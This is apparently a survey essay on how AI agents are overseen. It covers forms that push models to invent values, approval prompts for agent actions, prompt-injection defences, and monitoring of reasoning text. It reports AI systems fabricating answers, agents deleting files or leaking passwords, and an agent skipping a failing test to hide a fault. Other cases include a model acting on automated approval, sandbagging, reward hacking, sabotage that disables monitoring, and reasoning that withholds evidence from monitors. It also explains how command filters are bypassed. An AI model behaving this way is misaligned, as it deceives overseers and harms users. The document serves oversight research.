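Suppose the €48,200 did go to Halden Steel Services, and an AI system writes the incident report from a log of 31 entries. Entry 14 is the bank's record of the payment. Entry 17 is an unanswered request for the bank to return the money. Entry 19 is a note that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file for Halden Steel. Nobody has investigated the cause or looked for similar payments.

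The first schema has four required fields:

- **Amount:** a number
- **Cause:** "matching error", "typing error" or "fraud"
- **Recoverable:** "yes" or "no"
- **Other payments affected:** a whole number

The log contains enough evidence to fill in only the amount. A model that has to complete the record might enter 48,200, "matching error", "no" and 0, all of which are allowed values. The finance director would read that the agent confused two names, that the money is gone and that no other payment is affected. She or he would then have little reason to ask about fraud.

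The second schema allows "unknown" in the last three fields. It also pairs every field with an evidence field, which must hold the number of a log entry or "none". An accurate record now gives the amount as 48,200, citing entry 14, and marks the other three fields "unknown". The extra width is small. A fourth option for the cause adds 0.4 bits, and each evidence field adds five bits.

| Mistake in the report | First schema | Second schema |
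|---|---|---|
| The amount is missing | Software rejects the record | Software rejects the record |
| The amount is €84,200 | Looks valid | Software finds €48,200 in the cited entry |
| The model guesses "matching error" | Looks valid | The evidence is "none", or an entry that does not support the guess |
| The model enters 0 other payments, though nobody searched | Looks the same as a search that found none | The evidence is "none", or an entry about something else |
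| The model enters "unknown", though the log has the answer | Cannot happen | Looks valid until someone reads the log |
| There were two causes | The record shows one | The record shows one |

An evidence field helps only if someone checks the evidence it cites. Software can confirm that entry 17 exists, but a person or another model has to read the entry to see whether it supports the claim. Neither schema has a field for the account number in entry 19, which may be the only sign of fraud. A remarks field would let the AI mention the number, but it would also let the AI try to persuade the reader.

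### Whether models use "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a form makes a model less likely to say "I don't know". Usman gave thirteen models made-up social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. The only honest answer was that the post didn't show this. Each model answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, and in a form that required a value in every field. The percentages below, for seven of the models, are the share of answers that described a reaction anyway.

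| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a form can suppress doubt. It admitted the gap almost every time in prose and every time the form had an option for doing so, but it invented a reaction in all 40 trials when the form had no such option. For most of the other models, the form had less doubt to suppress. Six of the nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) already invented a reaction in at least 92% of their prose answers. Usman concludes that all nine ignored the option to admit the gap, but Gemma 4 26B invented reactions less often with that option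 than in prose.

Two Claude models scored low on the strictest form for another reason. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of a record in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. A person can read such an explanation, but a program built to read records treats it as a crash.

A model may not enter "unknown" even when a form allows it. Usman tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which rules out a prose reply, and kept "insufficient evidence" among the legal values. The models invented a reaction in every trial. They never chose "insufficient evidence" for the crowd's mood, and they never left the themes of the replies or a typical reaction blank. In 12 of about 200 trials, they chose that option for how controversial the post was, after describing the reaction in the other fields.

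The type of field also matters. In a second test, a customer had phoned a support line and nobody had transcribed the call. The form required GPT-5.5 to choose the customer's mood from a closed list, and it chose one in all 20 trials, often inferring frustration from the ticket's high priority. The form also required a quotation, but the model wrote that none was available, because a text field has room for a disclaimer. All three Claude models declined to describe this customer, including Sonnet, which had invented a crowd's reaction 90% of the time. With a transcript, all four models filled in the form correctly, so they were not simply avoiding the task.

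Instructions may not fix the problem. Usman told six models not to infer a mood and to say when they had no data. On the strict form, these instructions made no difference for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, while Phi-4 went from inventing a reaction every time to never doing so. With ten trials per model, the test could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Some developers tell models to fill in required fields even when the source lacks the value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to enter the first value on a closed list, or a hash sign in a text field, if the schema sets no default. A reader will recognise "#" as filler. On the incident form, however, a model following this rule would enter "matching error" whenever the log gave no cause, because that option comes first on the list.

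Leaving gaps in a record can also preserve the rest of it. *ExtractBench* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with the structured-output modes of three AI providers on 210 extractions from complex documents. The structured-output modes lowered the share of valid records, partly because they support only some kinds of schema. With ordinary prompting, a model could skip a difficult field or leave it empty and still get the others right.

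### Whether the format makes answers worse

The cases so far had no right answer. When there is one, a required format might make the model less likely to find it. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models of that time the same problems with different format rules. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in prose and 49% when the prompt set out a JSON schema, while Gemini 1.5 Flash got 89% either way. Forms did better on classification, where Gemini improved markedly at choosing among 49 diseases when it had to answer in JSON.

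One cause was the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 had to give the last letter of each word in a list, it always put the answer before the reasoning if JSON mode was on. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. Putting the reasoning field first in the schema avoids this.

In May 2026, Ray reported losses in models small enough to run on a user's own device. Ray tested three models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1,000 simple problems each, in several formats. In one format, Ray only requested JSON in the prompt. In another, Ray used constrained decoding to enforce a schema with room for only the answer.

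| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The schema barely changed the number of right answers that software could use. It mainly turned broken records, which software would have rejected, into valid records with wrong answers. About one in five valid records was right when the prompt included a request for JSON, and about one in nine when the decoder enforced the schema. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema because it had done badly without it.

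In Ray's calendar test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries, with and without an enforced schema. Every entry was valid in both cases, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under the schema, the only mistake was the length of the meeting.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a more favourable verdict in October. They prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the schema permits the right answer. At each step towards that answer, the model gives some share of its probability to legal tokens. If Z is the product of those shares, then

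P(right answer with the mask) = P(right answer without it) / Z.

If the schema allows the right answer, its probability stays the same or rises, since Z is at most 1. For example, when Z is 0.8, a probability of 40% rises to 50%. If the schema excludes the right answer, its probability falls to zero. In the incident report, the right answer for the cause is "unknown", which the first schema excludes.

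Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on maths and last-letter problems. With the same prompt and expected format, masking matched or beat free generation throughout. Some of the gains came from how the outputs were scored. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside a JSON record, masking raised its score on school maths from 0% to 86.7%, but without masking the scoring software could parse only 0.2% of its outputs. The software rejected even a correct record if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers. When the models reasoned freely and a second step produced the record, almost every output could be parsed and masking added between 0.6 and 3.1 points.

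Rules about the answer itself produced larger gains. Enforcing the format alone had not improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy, but requiring exactly four letters for a list of four names raised it from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya", and the rule restored the missing letter. The rule also removes a clue for reviewers, who could have seen that "oya" was too short. The 29% of answers that are still wrong under the rule also have four letters.

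The two papers seem to conflict largely because they compare different things. Ray's enforced schema left no room for intermediate steps, whereas a model that was only asked for JSON could ignore the request and work the problem out first. The arithmetic results fit this explanation, since only a third of the records were valid when JSON was merely requested, and accuracy fell from 32% to 5% when the schema was enforced. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format fixed, so their result provides little evidence about switching to a form that leaves out the reasoning.

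The calendar test is harder to reconcile with the proof. By the formula above, masking can change accuracy by no more than the share of outputs that would be invalid without it. All 200 unmasked entries were valid, which puts that share below about 1.5%, yet accuracy fell by 43.5 points with masking. Something besides the removal of invalid entries must have differed. The decoder may have required a field order or spacing that the validity check did not, or the software that ran the model may have behaved differently. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed between two such programs, and treats the loss as a property of the whole setup. A loss like this one matters to developers who measure it, but it is weak evidence against masking itself.

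Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder. They tested six open-weight models on three reasoning tasks in four formats, for 72 combinations. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the change already appeared when the prompt requested the format without enforcement. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing from such a request, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths when the decoder enforced XML, another record format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which software accepts but a human reader would spot at once.

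Results in all three 2026 papers favour letting the model reason freely and fill in the form afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a free answer followed by a separate formatting step improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. In a small test by Ray, working first and formatting the answer later gave 40.7% correct, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema. Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap on the last-letter task, where Qwen3 1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside the record and 65.2% when it reasoned first, with constrained decoding in both cases. Reasoning first may also help reviewers, who can compare the record with the text it came from.

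### What happened when radiologists moved to forms

Radiologists traditionally dictate their findings as prose, but many hospitals now use templates or menus instead. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies of the change. Most reported some benefit, such as fewer missing details or more satisfied doctors, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak overall.

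Forms usually make reports more complete. In *The influence of structured reporting*, Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 doctors, nearly all in training, to write up ultrasound cases in prose or on a form. The structured reports contained 72% of the expected items, and the prose reports contained 21%. Accuracy scores, which measured agreement with an expert's report, were 77% for the structured reports and 13% for the prose reports.

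The expert's report listed every normal region as normal, and doctors earned accuracy points for doing the same. The form prompted them for each region, while a doctor writing prose would often describe only the problem. The scores therefore do not show that doctors with forms recognised six times as much disease, and Weimer and colleagues warn that their measure is not diagnostic accuracy. The gap in completeness also depends on what the graders count. *Structured panendoscopy reports improve report completeness and documentation time* found a smaller gap for examinations of the throat and upper airways, 82% against 66%.

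One of the better-designed studies in the review had the opposite result. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, Johnson, Chen and colleagues had 34 trainee radiologists dictate reports on 25 brain scans. Four months later, 16 of them dictated reports on the same scans again, while the other 18 built theirs from menus of standard phrases. In the menu group, completeness fell from 68.7 to 54.3 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. In the dictation group, completeness rose from 67.8 to 71.7 and accuracy rose by one point.

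In *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (Wake Forest University School of Medicine, 2009), the trainees also watched a video of a senior doctor interpreting each scan. They had heard the findings before they opened the software, which suggests that the loss occurred when they wrote the reports. Their most common complaints were that the system constrained what they could report and took too long. The company that made the software had closed by the time the results appeared, and a better menu might have done less harm.

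A field on a form can remind someone to look for a finding, but they may still miss it. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) compared structured and prose reports on 60 patients with brain tumours. Thirty per cent of the prose reports did not say whether the tumour affected areas that control functions such as movement or speech, an item the form always covered. Yet the structured reports missed a 4.5 mm tumour on a nerve and a small stroke that the prose reports mentioned, although the form asked about both kinds of finding. The radiologist who used the form had no clinical information about the patients, which may partly explain these misses. Similarly, Lin and colleagues (2014), whose study Nobel and colleagues reviewed, found that a checklist for neck scans reduced missed findings other than fractures but not missed fractures.

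Templates can also add errors. *Structured reporting* (Francis, 2019) describes preloaded phrases that doctors forget to delete, such as "no gallstones" in the report of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder. The phrase is a default, much like the first item on a model's list of causes.

Such an entry may get less scrutiny because of where it appears. In *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting*, evaluators trusted structured reports more than prose, giving them an average rating of 5.97 against 4.27. The structured reports omitted far fewer key features, 3% against 96%, so the extra trust was largely deserved. However, a dentist wrote the structured reports, while radiologists wrote the prose. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, a study of leg artery scans, supervisors also spent less time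 reviewing and editing structured reports.

Hospitals have begun to let AI fill in these forms. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* describes a system that copies an AI tool's findings on chest X-rays into a structured report for a radiologist to complete. The system cut the average reporting time from about 86 seconds to 67, and the reports scored as well for completeness and correctness as those radiologists structured by hand. The system put all 294 of the tool's findings in the right fields. It would have copied a false finding just as reliably, and the radiologist would have had to notice the error in a form that was already filled in.

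## Fixed actions and function calls: what an approver sees

A reviewer can correct a mistake in a report before anyone relies on it, but a mistake in an approved action takes effect straight away. The person reading an approval prompt therefore has to work out from the proposed action what will happen next. Designers often call such actions fixed because the agent picks them from a short list of functions or commands, but the word covers two very different cases.

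The payment agent's function pays a given sum to a given supplier for a given invoice. A reviewer who reads these three arguments knows almost exactly what approval will do. A coding agent may instead ask to run `python3 setup.py`, which executes whatever instructions are in the file `setup.py`. Those instructions might install a program, delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. The command is shorter than the payment call, and its 16 characters are the same in every case, so the reviewer cannot tell from the command alone what the file will do.

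### Counting the effects behind a prompt

If n different effects are still possible after an approver has read the prompt, the approver may lack up to log₂ n bits of information about what they are approving. When the payment call is shown with all its arguments, n is 1 and no information is missing. If the screen shows only the function's name, all 45 bits of the agent's choice are hidden. A script of 1,000 keyboard characters could hide about 6,600 bits, although most strings of that length are not working programs. In Mahran's terms, every version of `setup.py` falls into one cell, so the approver has to treat them all alike.

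Permissions change this count even when the text stays the same. If the computer lets the script write only to a single empty folder and blocks its access to the internet, most of the harmful effects are gone. Conversely, a payment call can become harmful without any change to its text. If someone altered a bank account number in the supplier list last week, a call that names the right supplier now sends the money elsewhere. A visible effect can be harmful too, as with a wrong payment to Halden Steel Services, but then the reviewer can see the name and has a chance to notice the mistake.

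A longer approval request doesn't necessarily describe a wider action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a script that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The script changed only that word, but it also checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message and searched for the result. In the paper's tests, Codex's longest command for a simple file operation ran to 330 characters.

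### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to known harm. Agents wiped whole drives, overwrote source code and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

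User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the person had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, a common response to approval fatigue. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. The `python3 setup.py` example is one of these. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised any code hidden in the script. At least six reports belong to both groups.

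The study is good evidence that uninformative prompts contribute to real damage, but its counts are weak evidence of how often approvers face them. People publish accounts of lost files far more readily than accounts of approvals that went well. The counts also depend on labels that an AI agent assigned to most of the reports, using categories the researchers had developed by hand on the first 100. The researchers then reviewed its labels.

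Many coding agents try to reduce the number of prompts with filters that compare a command's text with lists of allowed and forbidden patterns. These filters fail because of the same gap between text and effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from using `unlink` or a line of Python instead. An allowed command can also do different things depending on its arguments and the files around it. Such filters contributed to 52 reports. Codex's prompt for the one-word replacement included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files. A user who chose it would have authorised edits to any file the agent could reach.

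### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An approver can know exactly what a step does and still miss that it completes something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. As with the two oracles that each supplied half an answer, checking each part separately would miss the problem. The approver has to connect the attachment with a step several actions back and with the user's original restriction.

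Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that makes this connection. A recorder outside the agent logs every call and its effects, and it tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorded ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The rule may list too many sources, because the agent may not have copied from every input, but it keeps a sensitive source from dropping out of the record. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact pending action, and a statement of their combined effect, with links to the supporting events. For the invoices, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The reviewer decides whether that breaks the restriction.

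Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the screen, twenty people on each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
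| The same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts by consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is thin. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Real approvers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and may look less carefully.

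The statements in this experiment were always correct. In practice, a monitor has to infer them from the recorded events, and Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violating actions and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless ones. It caught 86% of violations that built up over several steps, but only 64% when the recorder missed some events. When the monitor could block actions by itself, attacked runs ending in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Software can therefore stop many of these actions without a person, provided someone has stated the restriction and the record is complete. When the monitor misses a violation, the approver sees a confidently worded summary that omits it.

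Where the evidence appears also affects whether AI agents catch their own harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment that paused agents just before a final confirmation and asked whether they should submit or stop. They answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact that made the action harmful was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several steps earlier. People may remember more or less than these agents, but a designer can spare them from relying on memory by putting the relevant fact on the approval screen.

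Sorting actions into broad kinds of consequence helps much less. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than asking about every action did.

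Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. A category such as "sending information" includes both messages the user wants and messages the user would forbid, so the label does little to separate them. But Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the weaker protection.

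### Previews and reversible actions

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens, such as the finished email with its recipients or the list of files to be deleted. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that participants who wanted no interruptions during a file search still required confirmation before the agent sent an email. The paper recommends previews for actions that are irreversible or visible to other people. Previews add delay, and in a long task the software may be unable to preview step five until it has the result of step four.

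The easiest way to find out what a script does is often to run it where it can do no harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state. To test YoloFS, they wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted the documentation. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on YoloFS, noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks.

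In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as normal. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and took this to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held the changes back for the user to reject, but the test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the damage. A list of changed files gives the approver better evidence than a command does, but it can be long, and the approver has to know which deletions were supposed to happen.

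YoloFS also asks for permission by file path, and the user's answer applies to every command that touches that path. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user decisions per task and completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 decisions and 98% without it. Codex completed all the tasks and also averaged 0.4 decisions, because it ran commands in a restricted area first and asked only when a command had to leave it.

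No file system can undo everything. Deleting a sent email from the outbox doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox, and a password stays exposed once a program has read it. YoloFS therefore has to require permission before a program opens a sensitive file. Other actions can be made reversible by delaying them. If the finance department held every payment until the evening, a reviewer could cancel the one to Halden Steel Services that afternoon, but every other supplier would also wait for its money. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at that time worked from start to finish and let users inspect only the final result. That works for changes that are still waiting for acceptance, but it can't stop emails the agent has already sent.

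Some small changes alter what the agent can do afterwards. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval, because the agent's own permission settings are stored there. Editing one line of those settings could remove the approval prompts from every later action, so it could affect much more than a thousand-line edit to a project file.

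### Narrower arguments

Designers can also replace an open command with functions whose arguments have fixed types. The agent then asks to delete a named file instead of writing a script to do it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses requests of this kind so that the software checking them never has to interpret a command. Each approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that will run, which prevents an agent from showing the approver one action and carrying out another. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time under this design. But the system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

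A typed argument can still be false. In *Janus* (2026), a language model declared the size of a loan and a program compared that figure with the lender's limit. In two sets of tests, the program refused all 41 loans that the model declared to be over the limit, but it paid seven others because the model had declared less than the amount in the request. A program avoids this error if it reads the figure from the original document, as the payment system can do with an invoice.

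Types can also restrict what one part of an agent passes to another. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split the agent into a part that reads untrusted text but can't act on it and a part that acts without seeing that text. The reading part can't pass on an attacker's sentence because it may send only whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list that the designers have checked, with a limit on how many it can send at once.

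| Task | Success without the defence | Success with typed messages | Attacks that succeeded without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

With typed messages, no attack succeeded in any of the three tasks. The agents lost less usefulness when the task fitted the types well. A shopping agent can do its work with two scores out of ten for each customer review, and an agent can schedule a meeting from a list of free hours. For a software bug, the reading part could send one of 52 categories, an estimate of the size of the repair, and the files and lines to look at. It could not pass on the user's description of what had gone wrong, and the agent made about a third fewer successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable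 set of fields for bugs. Their method stops commands but not lies, so a dishonest review can still raise a product's score.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, lets the reading part send short hints in ordinary language, limited to 100 characters each for bug fixing. The agent repaired 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent and none when the two parts could not communicate. It cost about twice as much to run. When the researchers designed attacks for this system, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of 232 runs, or 4.7%. Allowing longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. The two papers used different sets of bugs, so the difference between 45.0% in the earlier paper and 62.5% here is only a rough measure of how much the extra text helped.

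### Approving plans and editing arguments

A reviewer can approve the whole plan at the start instead of approving actions one at a time. This makes it easier to see how the steps combine. In the invoice example, though, the agent changed course after reading the supplier's note, so approving the plan would have helped only if something had then held the agent to it. Holding an agent to its plan also has a drawback, because the agent may need to act on what it learns along the way. Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that plans the task before looking at any untrusted material. It completed 30.9% of the tasks in a set covering office work, travel and banking, while an unprotected agent completed 61.9%. The researchers had reduced the number of retries CaMeL was allowed, but its developers also reported only about 35%.

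*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a study that combined the two forms of approval. Users first edited the agent's step-by-step plan, then approved or changed each action as it came up. Combining the two lets a person change later actions when an early step turns out differently than expected, but they have to review the task twice.

Editing an action also sends the agent much more information than allowing or denying it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers developers a plain confirmation and an option called return of control, which lets a person change the parameters or add context before the action runs. LangChain, a widely used software library for agents, lets developers choose whether a person may approve, edit or reject each kind of call. A reviewer who picks Halden Steel from the supplier list sends 12 bits instead of one and corrects the payment at the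 same time. Editing works well for a few short arguments, but hardly anyone could repair a long script inside an approval prompt, and a hurried reviewer may choose the wrong supplier.

The amount of supervision can also vary with the stakes. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. This approach requires recognising which actions are consequential, which is fairly easy for a button marked "Pay" but hard for a command such as `python3 setup.py`.

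Users can't always tell when an agent will ask for permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most offered either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely inspect or control. With the Claude chatbot's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to see every action before it happened.

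## Free-form reasoning text as evidence of misbehaviour

Even an approver who can see every effect of an action may not know why the agent chose it. Take a coding agent that maintains the manufacturer's payment software. One of the software's automatic tests fails, and the agent adds a line that makes the test program skip it. Two runs of the agent could end in exactly this edit after different reasoning text:

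- "This test checks the old format for supplier files. According to the migration notes, the company dropped that format in March. Skip the test."
- "I can't work out why this test fails. The task counts as finished only when no test fails. Skip the test."

Two agents make the same edit, one to tidy up and the other to hide a fault that could send money to the wrong account. A reviewer who sees only the edit has to treat them alike. If the two cases are equally common, the reviewer can only guess which one this is, but the reasoning text can supply the missing information. It also gives the reviewer something to check, namely whether the migration notes mention the old format.

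OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's most capable models, describes real cases of this kind. A model that does badly on a test of its abilities may be incapable or deliberately underperforming, and its actions can look the same either way. In simulations that the UK AI Security Institute ran, Astra sometimes asked the user for permission to act, received only automated messages and went ahead. Judged by its actions alone, Astra could have honestly misunderstood the messages, but in some runs its reasoning text showed that it had recognised them as automated.

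### Why models write down their reasons

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares reasoning text to the working people jot down during a hard maths problem. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, or stages of calculation, before it picks the next token, which limits how much it can work out in one step. To work out more, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input.

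In the transformer, the standard design for language models, later layers can send results back to earlier ones only through the reasoning text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through this text. They add that models tend to write out even steps they could do internally. Reviewers can benefit from this tendency too, but later models might lose it.

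Korbak and colleagues also give a reason to trust reasoning text more than an explanation of a finished answer. Developers usually reward a model only for its final answer, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good and can contain things that training would punish in an answer. For example, models that misbehaved have written "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning. This advantage may shrink if developers start rewarding reasoning text for looking harmless or being short.

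The argument for showing reviewers this text depends on three conditions:

- **Readable:** the reviewer can understand the text.
- **Accurate:** the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.
- **Read:** somebody reads it in time to act on it.

The last condition can fail for ordinary reasons. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident involving the company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI said its system for monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught them, but it was not running at the time. Davies and Bearman also ask whether a model needs to write down its reasoning, and whether the text helps a monitor catch more than it would from actions alone.

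### Monitors with and without the reasoning text

A monitor is a human or machine reader that flags suspicious behaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model did or why. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, summarise two influential studies. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors caught more reward hacking by coding agents when reading the agents' reasoning text than when seeing only their actions. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broad set of tests on which reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

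In Guan and colleagues' tests, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. Some questions are about whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer, some are about which steps the model took, and others are about a measurable property of the output, such as a reward hack. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

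OpenAI used these tests to compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors again did substantially better with the reasoning text than with actions alone, and longer reasoning generally helped them. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning text revealed less than Sol's, largely because it often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote much less reasoning, and sometimes none. Its actions and answers revealed more than Sol's, partly because its answers more often mentioned the planted influence, but a monitor that could see everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

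The models also worded their reasoning differently. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into parts), while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. Astra's wording gave a monitor less evidence of misbehaviour, though OpenAI does not treat it as proof that Astra was hiding anything. Sol's more open reasoning text sometimes caused false alarms, however, because it mentioned hacks that Sol had tried and then removed.

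Reasoning text matters less when the action itself is plainly harmful. In another test, OpenAI told the models to do a normal coding task and also sabotage copies of its internal services, for example by disabling monitoring. Monitors that saw the actions caught far more of the sabotage than monitors that saw only the reasoning. A monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing when it saw both.

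In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang show where the reasoning text helps a monitor most. They tested small open models on eight kinds of question and added a clue to each prompt. In five kinds, the clue was the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the answer should take into account. The monitor had to say whether the model had used the clue.

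The score adjusts for questions the model could have answered without the clue. Suppose a model gets a question right in one of four attempts without the clue and in all four with it. At least three quarters of its right answers with the clue depend on it. If the monitor flags two of those four answers, its score is 50% divided by 75%, or 67%. The maximum score is 100%. The table gives the results for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

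| Task | Clue | Monitor reads only the final response | Monitor reads only the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | A condition | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Preferences | A condition | 83.1% | 99.7% |
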